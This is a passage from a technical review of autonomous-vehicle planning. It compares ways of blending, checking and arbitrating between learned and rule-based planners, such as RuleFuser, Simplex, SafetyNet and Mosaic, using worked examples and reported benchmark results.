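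Stopping and passing tie when 66.5 + 0.05E equals 24.5 + 0.9E, which happens when the total, E, is about 49. With a prior weight of 1,000, they would tie at about 495.

The probabilities change gradually, but the car can carry out only one plan, so its behaviour changes abruptly at the tie. If the estimate fluctuates around 49 as the car approaches, the chosen plan could alternate between braking and pulling out.

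Stopping may also be the wrong choice. When evidence is low, the system takes the action that scores highest under the rules, and it has little data to correct them if they are wrong. With these invented scores, it waits behind the wreck indefinitely. RuleFuser's actual seven rules would rank passing above stopping if the map marked the oncoming lane as drivable.

The rules also cannot veto a plan. Suppose the network misclassifies the wreck as the end of a queue that is about to move, and assigns 900 of its 1,000 units of evidence to continuing. Continuing then has a probability of 909/1,100, or 0.83. If the rules had given continuing a prior probability of zero, its final probability would still be 0.82, because the evidence is added to the prior. Ranking collisions as the worst violation therefore makes little difference when the evidence greatly exceeds the prior weight.

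For minor rules, this flexibility is partly intended. Patrikar and colleagues note that human driving often violates strict traffic rules, and a planner that learns from people should be able to learn when they do so sensibly. But the same formula applies to every rule, so if most recorded drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, the data will push the planner towards exceeding it there too.

### Training in one city and testing in another

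Patrikar and colleagues tested the Boston-trained and Singapore-trained networks on new recordings from both cities. They compared RuleFuser with the rules alone and with an imitation planner, which was the same network with a uniform prior that favours no candidate.

They tried 15 prior weights and reported the one with the best safety score on validation data from the training city, so the weight was not tuned on the unfamiliar city.

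Each planner produced a three-second plan for each scene. The researchers counted how many plans would hit another road user, assuming everyone else moved as recorded, and how many would leave the road. The safety score combines the two and runs from 0 (safest) to 100. A plan that only leaves the road scores 33.3, one that only collides scores 66.7, and one that does both scores 100. The average score is therefore (2 × collision rate + off-road rate)/3, with both rates in per cent.

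| Trained in | Tested in | Planner | Collisions | Off-road | Safety score | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | Imitation | 0.76% | 0.10% | 0.55 | 0.41 m |
| – | Boston | Rules | 1.12% | 0.03% | 0.76 | 1.04 m |
| Boston | Boston | RuleFuser | 0.74% | 0.05% | 0.51 | 0.70 m |
| Boston | Singapore | Imitation | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.55 | 0.76 m |
| – | Singapore | Rules | 0.36% | 0.01% | 0.25 | 1.08 m |
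| Boston | Singapore | RuleFuser | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.23 | 0.96 m |
| Singapore | Singapore | Imitation | 0.39% | 0.14% | 0.31 | 0.44 m |
| Singapore | Singapore | RuleFuser | 0.29% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.80 m |
| Singapore | Boston | Imitation | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.75 | 0.57 m |
| Singapore | Boston | RuleFuser | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.61 | 0.85 m |

Patrikar and colleagues report an average safety improvement of 38.43% over imitation in unfamiliar scenes. This figure is the average of the improvements in two cities. The score, where lower is safer, fell by 58.18% in Singapore, from 0.55 to 0.23, and by 18.67% in Boston, from 0.75 to 0.61.

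In Singapore, RuleFuser and the rules alone both beat an imitation planner trained there, which scored 0.31. The rules alone scored 0.25, so they are a stronger baseline than imitation. RuleFuser improved on their score by 8%, and its collision rate was lower by only two plans in 10,000. The results include no margin of error, so a difference this small could be chance.

The improvement in Boston is smaller but is better evidence for blending. The rules did about as poorly there as imitation (0.76 versus 0.75, where lower is better), largely because of their constant-velocity forecast, yet combining the two lowered the score to 0.61. Across the unfamiliar cities, RuleFuser improves on the better of its two components by an average of about 13%.

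The rules compared better with imitation when the imitation planner was driving in an unfamiliar city. In Boston, they scored 0.21 worse than an imitation planner trained there but only 0.01 worse than one trained in Singapore. In Singapore, they beat the planner trained there by 0.06 and the one trained in Boston by 0.30. But the city mattered at least as much as familiarity, since the rules beat both imitation planners in Singapore but neither in Boston. An average scene had 11.26 neighbouring vehicles in Boston and 3.23 in Singapore, and a crude forecast of other cars does less harm when there are fewer of them. RuleFuser's evidence measures how well the data covers a plan, so it does not reflect how badly the rules handle heavy traffic.

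The extra safety made the driving less like a human's. Even in familiar Boston, where the network should have had most of the influence, the average distance from the human's path rose from 0.41 to 0.70 metres. A prior weight chosen for safety gives the rules considerable influence everywhere.

All of these tests were open-loop, which may have exaggerated the rules' collision rate in Boston. In the rear-end collision that Patrikar and colleagues examined, the car behind followed its recorded path, whereas a real driver might have braked. The tests also can't show whether a car would switch back and forth between two plans.

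### Fixed proportions

Blending could make driving safer even without measuring the amount of evidence, because a plan that both planners rate fairly highly may be safer than the top-ranked plan of either. Suppose the imitation planner gives three plans probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, while the rule-based planner gives them 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. An equal mixture gives 0.275, 0.40 and 0.325, so it selects the second plan, which neither planner ranked first.

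Patrikar and colleagues tested this alternative by mixing the two planners in a fixed proportion:

q = λ · q_imitation + (1 − λ) · q_rules

RuleFuser uses the same formula but sets λ to E/(N_prior + E), which changes with the scene. In the example at the wreck, total evidence of 1,000 gives the data 91% of the weight, and total evidence of 10 gives it 9%. With λ fixed at 0.5, the probability of selecting passing would be 0.57, however few recordings supported it.

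In plots of safety against distance from the human's path for a range of settings, RuleFuser did better than the fixed mixture, which supports weighting by evidence. But the plots pool familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so they don't show how a fixed mixture would have done in only Boston, the unfamiliar city. It might have achieved much of the improvement there.

The evidence totals raise the same doubt. The Boston-trained network's total evidence fell 66%, from 10.4 million in Boston to 3.5 million in Singapore. The Singapore-trained network's total fell only 21%, from 1.07 million in Singapore to 0.85 million in Boston. In a scene with average evidence, a 21% fall can lower the data's share of the weight by at most 6 percentage points, from 53% to 47%, whatever the prior weight. A 66% fall can lower it by up to 27 points.

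RuleFuser's behaviour fits this. With the network trained in Boston, RuleFuser's distance from the human's path was 46% of the way from the imitation planner's distance to the rule-based planner's in Boston, and 63% of the way in Singapore. With the network trained in Singapore, the figures were 56% and 60%, so the average blend was almost the same in both cities, though the weights may still have varied a lot between scenes within each city.

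The small fall may be partly correct, since many scenes in the new city resemble the training data. Moving the Singapore network to Boston also increased the error less than moving the Boston network to Singapore. In Boston, the Singapore network's average distance from the human's path was 39% greater than that of a network trained there, while in Singapore the Boston network's was 73% greater than that of a locally trained one.

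### Evidence is not a literal count

The formula treats evidence as a number of drivers, but the totals can't be real counts. In the earlier version, which predicted trajectories rather than planning them, total evidence was 78 billion in Boston and 54 billion in Singapore, although the whole 1,300-hour nuPlan dataset contains only about 4.7 million seconds. A later predictor gave 151,000 and 42,000 for the same two cities. Density depends on how the network spreads out its features, so its scale can change from one trained network to the next.

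A prior weight of 100 could therefore dominate with one network and be negligible with another, so engineers have to tune it. Comparisons of evidence mean little unless they are made within the same network.

The predictors also show that a blend isn't always safer than its components. In Singapore, an unfamiliar city, the later predictor's most likely trajectory collided in 0.55% of cases, compared with 0.37% for the rules, and left the road in 0.51%, compared with 0.01%. In the earlier version, the rules alone had the lowest rates in both cities. Both predictors were about as accurate as the network alone, so their priors probably had little influence. The tuned planner beat both of its components, but the method itself doesn't guarantee this.

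### Weighting by recent accuracy

A system can also judge its components by how well they have just performed. In 2023, Veer, Sharma and Pavone, in *Multi-Predictor Fusion*, did this for forecasts of other vehicles, using a forerunner of RuleFuser's rule-based planner. At each step, the system compares where a vehicle went with what each predictor had forecast. Let b be the weight on the learned predictor, 1 − b the weight on the rules, and L the ratio of how well the two forecasts fitted. Then

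α = L · b/(1 − b)

b_new = (1 − γ) · α^η/(1 + α^η) + γ · b₀

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, slows the response to each observation. The small constant γ pulls the weight back towards its starting value b₀ in case the vehicle changes its behaviour.

Suppose the weights start equal, η is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. If the learned forecast fits four times as well as the rules' forecast, α is 4, its square root is 2, and the learned forecast's new weight is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.05 = 0.65. A second result like this raises the weight to about 0.71.

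This would correct for a bad forecast in heavy traffic, which RuleFuser's evidence can't detect. But the system can identify an unreliable predictor only after it has made poor predictions, whereas RuleFuser can reduce the network's influence before the first mistake. The method is also harder to apply to a car's own plans, because the car can observe what another driver did but not what an expert would have done in its place. *Rethinking the Safety Case for Risk-Aware Social Embodied Intelligence* (Patrikar, 2025) suggests using past performance and the danger of the situation alongside the measure of unfamiliarity.

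### A physics prior for rough ground

The most direct evidence that this kind of blending works in closed loop comes from off-road robots. *PIETRA* (Cai, Queeney and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula with a physics-based prior. Its network predicts how much a robot's wheels will slip and how far the robot will tilt, and a separate planner uses these predictions to choose a route. On unfamiliar ground, the predictions move towards simple physical estimates. In one such estimate, grip falls steadily as a slope steepens, reaching zero at a chosen maximum.

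They trained on the smoother half of the terrain in a simulator and tested on rougher ground. The table shows the prediction errors. Repeating the training changed them by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

| Method | Familiar ground | Unfamiliar ground |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.74 | 3.08 |
| Physics alone | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Evidence weighting with a uniform prior | 2.72 | 3.35 |
| Abrupt switch to physics on unfamiliar ground | 2.72 | 2.95 |
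| Evidence weighting with a physics prior | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| The same, with physics also used in training | 2.68 | 2.78 |

In unfamiliar situations, the blend outperformed both of its components and the abrupt switch. The uniform prior did worst there, so detecting that the data is thin helps only if the system has something better to use. Also using the physics during training improved the predictions further.

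They then trained a small car on ten minutes of driving over flat ground and tested it on a course with bushes and a ramp. In 20 runs per method, the blend failed once, a system that avoided unfamiliar terrain failed three times, and the physics model alone failed four times. With so few runs, those differences could be due to chance, but the blend also had the best success rate in a larger set of simulated runs.

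Physics priors are an imperfect comparison for driving rules. A physics prior estimates a fact, such as how much a wheel will slip, so it makes sense for measurements to override it. A rule against collisions says what the car should do, and recordings of how other people drive are a weaker reason to override that.

Cai and colleagues train a small extra network to reduce the evidence by different amounts for different predictions, because the physics is more accurate for some than for others. A similar adjustment could help RuleFuser by letting it rely more on the rules for staying on the road, where they did well in both cities, and less for avoiding other cars in dense traffic.

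### Later combinations tested in closed loop

Patrikar's 2025 thesis still lists closed-loop testing of RuleFuser in nuPlan as future work. The combined planners that do have closed-loop results in nuPlan, including Le Large and colleagues' planner, use plan scores instead of evidence.

*SAH-Drive* reverses the roles in RuleFuser. It mostly uses the rule-based PDM-Closed in regular scenes and a learned planner in rare ones, on the grounds that simple rules describe ordinary driving well but can't cover every unusual case. The learned planner can also propose a wider range of movements.

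It also averages the best trajectory from each planner, with weights that grow exponentially with their scores, to temper aggressive proposals from the learned planner. If one planner steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of two equally scored paths leads straight into the obstacle. RuleFuser avoids this risk because it averages probabilities and then follows a single candidate.

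The two systems favor different components in a rare scene, and the better choice depends on what makes the scene rare. In Singapore, the rules' basic requirements still applied, and the Boston-trained network was less safe than the rules. At a blocked lane, giving PDM-Closed more weight would leave the car where it is.

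## Checking, replacing and choosing plans at run time

Blending lets the rules influence the choice of plan, but strong evidence can still outweigh a rule against collisions. A run-time check can reject a finished plan even if the learned planner assigns it high confidence. Designs differ mainly in what the car does after a plan is rejected.

### The Simplex design

The idea comes from conventional control engineering, where its standard form is the Simplex architecture. Simplex has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them.

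*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses list sorting to explain a principle that Sha pioneered. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the fast program with a time limit and allow it only to rearrange the items. If it finishes in time, a quick check tests whether the list is in order. If it misses the deadline or the list fails the check, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever errors the fast program contains.

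Driving has no such check, because nobody can confirm that a steering command is correct. Sha therefore tests only whether the system would still be within its safe limits after carrying out the command. If it might not be, the decision module rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command, even a poor one. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal controller is complex and specific to the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which engineers understand well. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

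Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call the states from which the simple controller can guarantee recovery the recoverable region. With R for that region, the switching rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) amounts to

command = advanced controller's command, if it leads to a state in R
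command = simple controller's command, otherwise

A run-time check has to trigger braking while the car can still stop. A car approaching a wreck at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 12.1 metres to stop. If it makes ten decisions a second, it covers 1.4 metres between decisions. At 14 metres from the wreck, continuing for one more step leaves 12.6 metres, so the decision module can allow it. At 13 metres, one more step would leave only 11.6, so the car has to brake now. A check that looked only for a collision during the next step would not trigger braking until the car was 1.4 metres away.

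The switching point also depends on the fallback. If the simple controller brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 24 metres to stop, so it must take over much earlier. A weak fallback interrupts the advanced controller more often. An incomplete proof also makes interruptions more frequent. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that restrictive mathematical certificates make switching rules conservative, because the decision module can rely only on states that the proof covers.

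Proving anything about the simple controller can be hard. Black-Box Simplex (Mehmood et al., 2021) avoids the need for such proofs. Before the advanced controller's command takes effect, a second controller computes a sequence of commands to follow it, and the decision module checks that sequence. If the sequence is safe, the system carries out the advanced command and stores the sequence. If not, it uses the last stored sequence that passed the check. Similarly, a car could always keep a checked stopping trajectory in reserve.

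### Replacing a command or adjusting it

Engineers call a run-time check of this kind a safety filter. Simplex replaces a rejected proposal completely. Other filters look for the smallest sufficient change:

u* = argmin ‖u − u_proposed‖², over all commands u that satisfy the safety conditions

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares Simplex and minimal-change filters on a simulated object whose controller sets only its acceleration. The advanced controller accelerates the object as hard as it can towards a limit. One version of the Simplex filter switches from full acceleration to full braking, but the object still overshoots the limit. A buffer around the switching region could prevent this. The minimal-change filter reduces the acceleration more gradually.

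Gradual adjustment preserves more of the planner's original plan, but it requires an optimisation at every step. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* also lists chattering, in which the command flips rapidly back and forth, as a weakness of filters that work this way, and recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power.

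### SafetyNet

Vitelli and colleagues applied a run-time check to whole trajectories. Their learned planner trained on 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, and they kept another 80 hours for testing. SafetyNet checks each trajectory in three ways:

- **Physical feasibility:** The acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering changes must stay within limits that the team obtained from vehicle tests and usually tightened for comfort.
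- **Legality:** The car must not run a stop sign or red light, violate another vehicle's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision risk:** The car must not overlap the forecast position of any other road user, and must keep a sufficient gap in both distance and time.

If a trajectory τ̄ fails any check, the car follows the closest alternative τᵢ that passes all of them:

τ = argmin ‖τ̄ − τᵢ‖₂

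For example, if the learned planner follows a bus too closely, the car will slow slightly rather than stop if both alternatives pass the checks. The alternatives are less useful at the wreck because they all follow the lane, so only the learned planner can propose driving slowly past the wreck.

In closed-loop simulation, where other vehicles could brake but not change their paths, the fallback had these effects:

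| Events per 1,000 miles | Learned planner alone | With fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The collision count includes coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, another road user or the road boundary, so not every counted collision is a crash. By this measure, the learned planner performed very poorly alone, with about one collision every 11 miles. Adding the fallback reduced the rate to about one every 217 miles.

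Uncomfortable braking fell, probably because the feasibility check limits jerk. Passiveness rose by 63 events per 1,000 miles because the car drove more cautiously. In these events, the car was much slower than the human driver and had fallen behind. Vitelli and colleagues regard the added passiveness as a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions.

Many of the errors the fallback caught were ordinary. The learned planner cut corners too closely and treated large vehicles as if they were car-sized, which in one scene would have led to a collision with a bus. The results therefore show that simple checks can correct a flawed planner, but provide less evidence about unfamiliar situations. With the fallback on, collisions stayed close to zero even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of data, so most of the protection evidently came from the checks rather than the quality of the planner.

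One failure that the checks missed shows why the switch to a fallback has to happen early. The learned planner had driven the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, and SafetyNet accepted this because it had no limit on how near the car could come to a lane boundary. When an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback couldn't keep a comfortable distance from it. In Simplex terms, the check had let the car leave the region from which the fallback could recover. A wider margin from the line would have prevented this, but SafetyNet would also have rejected more plans.

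The team then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and moved around parked cars. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time, but that share doesn't show how many of its interventions were necessary. The drive was also too short to confirm the improvement seen in simulation, because at the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, the car would average fewer than one collision in 150 miles.

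### A rule guard for end-to-end networks

SafetyNet checks trajectories, but some driving networks turn sensor data directly into steering and throttle commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that adjusts the final command of such a network without retraining it.

The command has two parts. The first, u, runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the second is the steering. Five rules each set a limit on one part:

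1. Do not drive into an obstacle on the planned path.
2. Keep to the speed limit.
3. Stop at red lights.
4. Yield to pedestrians.
5. Do not steer too sharply for the present speed.

The guard then chooses the permitted command closest to the network's own. For a red light, it first calculates the greatest speed from which the car could still stop in the remaining distance d, and then turns the difference from the present speed v into a limit on u:

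v_stop = √(2·a·d)
u ≤ (v_stop − v)/c

The guard keeps the result between −1 and 1, and the constant c determines how strongly it reacts. With 20 m left and braking of 4 m/s², v_stop is 12.6 m/s. If the car is travelling at 14 m/s and c is 5, the limit on u is about −0.27. If the network outputs a throttle of 0.3, the guard would replace it with gentle braking and leave the steering unchanged. The guard relaxes this limit when its confidence that the light is red is lower.

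The first rule uses the network's planned path, so the guard doesn't brake for every parked car near the road. If the network is clearly steering around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor it checks and allows the manoeuvre. This suits the wreck better than SafetyNet's lane-following alternatives, but it still depends on the network to find the way round.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attached the guard to TransFuser v6, a network trained by imitation, and tested it on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and type of hazard, but one has familiar objects and layouts and the other has unfamiliar ones.

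| Measure | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Success, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |

The reported 15% improvement in success is the relative gain on unfamiliar routes, or 10.6 percentage points. The share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, and the share with a collision with the road layout fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. But the share with a penalty for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts also increased. The driving score hardly changed because it penalises both collisions and delays.

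Whether the guard is worth using therefore depends on how often the car meets something unfamiliar. The guard raises the success rate by 10.6 points on unfamiliar routes and lowers it by 1.0 on familiar ones, so it improves the overall rate if more than about 9% of routes are unfamiliar. On Bench2Drive, another set of familiar scenarios, success fell by 4.2 points, and with that loss the threshold would be about 28%. These thresholds count a timeout as being as bad as a crash, so someone who cared mostly about collisions would accept the guard at a lower share of unfamiliar routes. The comparison is also imperfect because the figures for the network alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while those with the guard come from the researchers' own runs.

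In one failure, the network steered into the oncoming lane, and stopping was the only acceptable command left to the guard. Making the smallest permitted change to a bad plan can still leave the car in a bad position. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues accept that the guard "cannot invent a safe trajectory the planner never proposed". SafetyNet has the same limitation at the wreck.

### Switching to a second planner

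A full second planner can search for a new trajectory when the learned one is unacceptable. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on TransFuser++, an older network in the same family. They call the design dual-process, after the psychological theory that people think in both a fast, intuitive way and a slow, deliberate way.

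The system converts rules into a map of risk around the car. Other vehicles and pedestrians create smooth peaks, and leaving the road, entering an oncoming lane or crossing a solid line adds further risk. Written rules adjust these values to the situation. For example, an approaching ambulance has priority at a junction even if the car's own light is green. At each point on the network's planned path, the system adds up the risks. If the total exceeds 0.7 at any point, a second planner takes over and optimises a low-risk path towards the goal. It uses model predictive control, repeatedly simulating the car's motion a few seconds ahead and improving the plan.

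At the wreck, this design would always intervene in the slow pass, because being in the oncoming lane adds a risk of 3. The second planner could still plan a pass, since it penalizes using that lane but doesn't forbid it. The tests don't cover that situation.

The tests covered a car or ambulance running a red light. Janssen and colleagues varied the junction, the other vehicle's speed and the moment it appeared, which gave 160 scenarios.

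| Scenarios with | TransFuser++ alone | Dual-process design | TransFuser v6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision with the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| A collision with the road layout | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The reported 89% reduction covers only collisions with the other vehicle. All seven new collisions happened at one junction, where the second planner called for a sharper swerve than the car could make, and the car drifted out of its lane and hit trees or fences. If each collision happened in a different scenario, the total fell from 48 to 12, a reduction of 75%. The newer network had 8 collisions without a fallback, so in this test replacing the network helped at least as much as adding a second planner to the old one.

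The seven crashes show that a fallback needs checking too. SafetyNet applies its feasibility limits to its alternatives as well as to the learned planner's trajectory, and a similar check might have rejected the impossible turns. The dual-process system also received exact information from the simulator, including other vehicles' speeds and which of them were ambulances. It ran slower than real time, so it does not yet meet one of Sha's basic requirements for a fallback, which is to always produce its command in time.

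### Choosing between planners at every step

The designs so far use the learned planner's plan unless it fails a check. Arbitration instead compares proposals from several planners at every step. Mosaic, a system by Le Large and colleagues, arbitrates between the rule-based PDM-Closed and FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some rule-based post-processing.

Mosaic first checks each proposed trajectory, assuming that other road users keep a constant velocity, and rejects any that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. It then scores the remaining trajectories and follows the best one. If neither planner's proposal passes, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared. This replaces the planners' own emergency braking, which was gentler and worked only at low speeds.

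The stronger brake lets the two-second look-ahead prevent collisions at much higher speeds. The verifier first predicts a collision with a stationary obstacle when a car travelling at v m/s is 2v metres away. Braking at a m/s², the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so it can stop in time if v is no more than 4a. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, that limit is 32 m/s (115 km/h) at 8 m/s², but only 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) at the original 4.05 m/s². On ice, where the car might manage 1.5 m/s², the limit falls to 6 m/s (22 km/h), and the verifier would act too late at normal urban speeds.

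The score for a verified trajectory is a product:

S = S_collision · S_road · S_direction · G_progress · S_performance

The total is the product of factors between 0 and 1, so it is zero if any factor is zero. S_collision falls as the predicted overlap with another object increases. S_road is the share of the trajectory inside the drivable area, and S_direction is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how far the car drives against traffic. G_progress reduces the score of a trajectory in which the car hardly moves. S_performance is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 7), progress (5) and comfort (2).

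With invented values for the wreck, the result depends on the length of the pass:

| Plan | First three factors | G_progress | S_performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the wreck | 1 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Pass, short stretch against traffic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Pass, long stretch against traffic | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 |

The car passes a single wreck but waits behind a long line of them. Unlike a strict rule hierarchy, this formula lets enough progress make up for a partial violation, but not a complete one.

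### What checking and choosing each contribute

Le Large and colleagues separated the two effects by switching off parts of the system. The table covers the ordinary nuPlan scenes of Val14, with reactive traffic.

| System | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive*, original | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no verification | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
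| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive* with Mosaic's verifier | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Mosaic, complete | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

The researchers credit verification for the fall in collisions from 40 to 16. Either planner alone had about as few collisions with the same verifier, so having two didn't reduce them further. The counts are small, and the researchers treat the differences between 15, 16 and 17 as noise. The paper's headline reduction from 25 to 16 therefore comes from a stricter check and a harder brake, which a system with one planner could also use. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

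The Mosaic paper attributes the better score and the smaller number of zero-scoring scenes to choosing between planners. PDM-Closed's proposal scored higher in 28.8% of steps and FlowDrive*'s in 18.6%. The rest were ties, which go to FlowDrive* by design. Mosaic beat both planners in 8 of the 14 types of scene and matched the better one in 2. In the other 4, it scored up to 2.4 points below the better planner because it sometimes switched to the weaker one.

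Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions. They judged ten unavoidable, because the scene began with a crash about to happen or the recording contained objects that flickered or did not exist. In two more, the benchmark assigned fault to the wrong vehicle. The other four came from the constant-velocity forecast or from errors in the perception data. If this assessment is right, the verifier removed most of the collisions it could be expected to prevent in this test.

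Choosing between plans helps most in unusual scenes. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.10 with reactive traffic, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive* and 42.68 for PDM-Closed with Mosaic's verifier. Each row below covers only ten scenes.

| Type of scene | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive* | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 18.12 | 17.85 | 17.85 |
| Overtake parked vehicle | 9.19 | 26.63 | 26.85 |
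| Avoid crashed cars | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.80 |
| Medium traffic density | 61.20 | 41.00 | 62.01 |
| High traffic density | 61.72 | 38.62 | 63.02 |
| Low traffic density | 62.26 | 68.02 | 65.08 |
| Nudge around parked vehicle | 73.76 | 82.40 | 81.51 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 53.63 | 78.42 | 86.16 |

In most rows, Mosaic roughly matches the better of the two planners. A system that was given the type of scene in advance and always used the better planner for it would average about 49.6. Mosaic exceeds that by 4.5 points, of which 3.7 come from the scenes with crashed cars and most of the rest from those with jaywalkers.

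Two planners that each score zero alone can score above zero together because Mosaic chooses between their plans again at every step. One planner might pull out around the wreck and then propose a plan that would cause a collision, but the other could then propose a safe way to continue. The average score of 29.80 still suggests that the car failed in most of the ten scenes. In construction zones, choosing between the planners brought no benefit, presumably because neither proposed what was needed at any stage.

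### Waymo's validation layer

Research systems like these run mainly in simulation, but Waymo's blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes a check on cars that carry passengers without a driver. According to Waymo, a separate onboard system tests every trajectory that the main driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The system acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

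This is the company's own claim, and the description doesn't say how often the layer rejects a trajectory, how often it is right to do so, or what the car does next. Vitelli and colleagues, who worked in Toyota's self-driving division, did report that the fallback controlled the car for 7.9% of driving time in their road tests. A similar figure from Waymo would be hard to interpret without the share of false alarms, but it would show how much the main software depends on the layer.

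Simplex relies on a checker simple enough to verify, whereas Waymo describes its layer as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning. A learned checker may recognise more kinds of danger than a short list of rules, but its training can have gaps. If the main software has the same gaps, a separate checker provides little protection.

### Failures that the planner and checker share

The chance that two safeguards both fail equals the product of their failure rates only if they fail independently. In Mosaic's ordinary scenes, PDM-Closed's proposals failed verification in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%. If those failures were independent, both planners would fail in about 0.0017% of steps. The actual figure was 0.12%, about 70 times higher, as one would expect if some scenes are hard for any planner. Using two planners still helped, because when one had no acceptable proposal,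 the other usually did.

A failure shared by the planner and the checker is more dangerous, because then nothing rejects the plan. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, both will treat the space where the pedestrian is standing as empty. The same problem can occur when they share a forecast, as PDM-Closed and Mosaic's verifier do. If another driver suddenly accelerates, both the plan and the check can be wrong.

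The systems differ in how much information the check shares with the planner:

| System | Where the check gets its information about obstacles |
|---|---|
| SafetyNet (Vitelli and colleagues) | The car's perception system, which also supplies the learned planner |
| Mosaic (Le Large and colleagues) | The recorded detections that both planners also use |
| Rule guard (Patiño Idarraga and colleagues) | The driving network's own outputs, plus radar measurements |
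| Dual-process design (Janssen and colleagues) | The driving network's detections, plus exact data from the simulator |

The same problem affects systems that adjust the path continuously. *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues) describes a controller that follows a network's waypoints while avoiding obstacles. When the network estimates that the car is at a junction, the controller triples the weight on avoiding obstacles and cuts the weight on following the waypoints to a third. But it takes the obstacles from a map the network produces, so the controller does not respond to an obstacle missing from that map.

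The rule guard reduces this risk by using radar to detect any solid object on the planned path, even one the network can't identify. In one test, the network steered the vehicle towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the vehicle. The guard still relies on the network for everything that radar doesn't measure, such as the colour of a traffic light.

### Synergistic Simplex

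A more complete solution is to give the checker its own perception. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which uses a simple geometric method to find obstacles in data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The method doesn't identify objects and involves no learning. It guarantees to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

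y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, it would guarantee to find an obstacle 0.7 metres tall at up to 20 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 15.5 m/s, or 56 km/h, if it responds at once. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit, and protecting against lower obstacles requires driving more slowly.

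Perception Simplex brakes the car to a full stop whenever the learned software misses an obstacle that the lidar method classifies as dangerous. But the lidar method has no lane information, so the car also brakes for objects beside its path. Synergistic Simplex gives the lidar method the lane boundaries that the learned software detects. The car then brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and does not respond to one further away.

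Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of which functions depend on which others. They allow the checker to use a learned output from the software it checks only if no path connects that output to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. The checker can use lane detection, but not a processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could disable the detector and the checker together.

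The design keeps the original guarantee for the case where only obstacle detection fails, but provides less protection if lane detection fails too. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an unsafe plan, f₂ the probability that an obstacle error does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error also disables the checker. If both learned functions have failed, the probabilities of an unsafe plan are:

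| Design | Formula | With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.90 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.50 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.70 |

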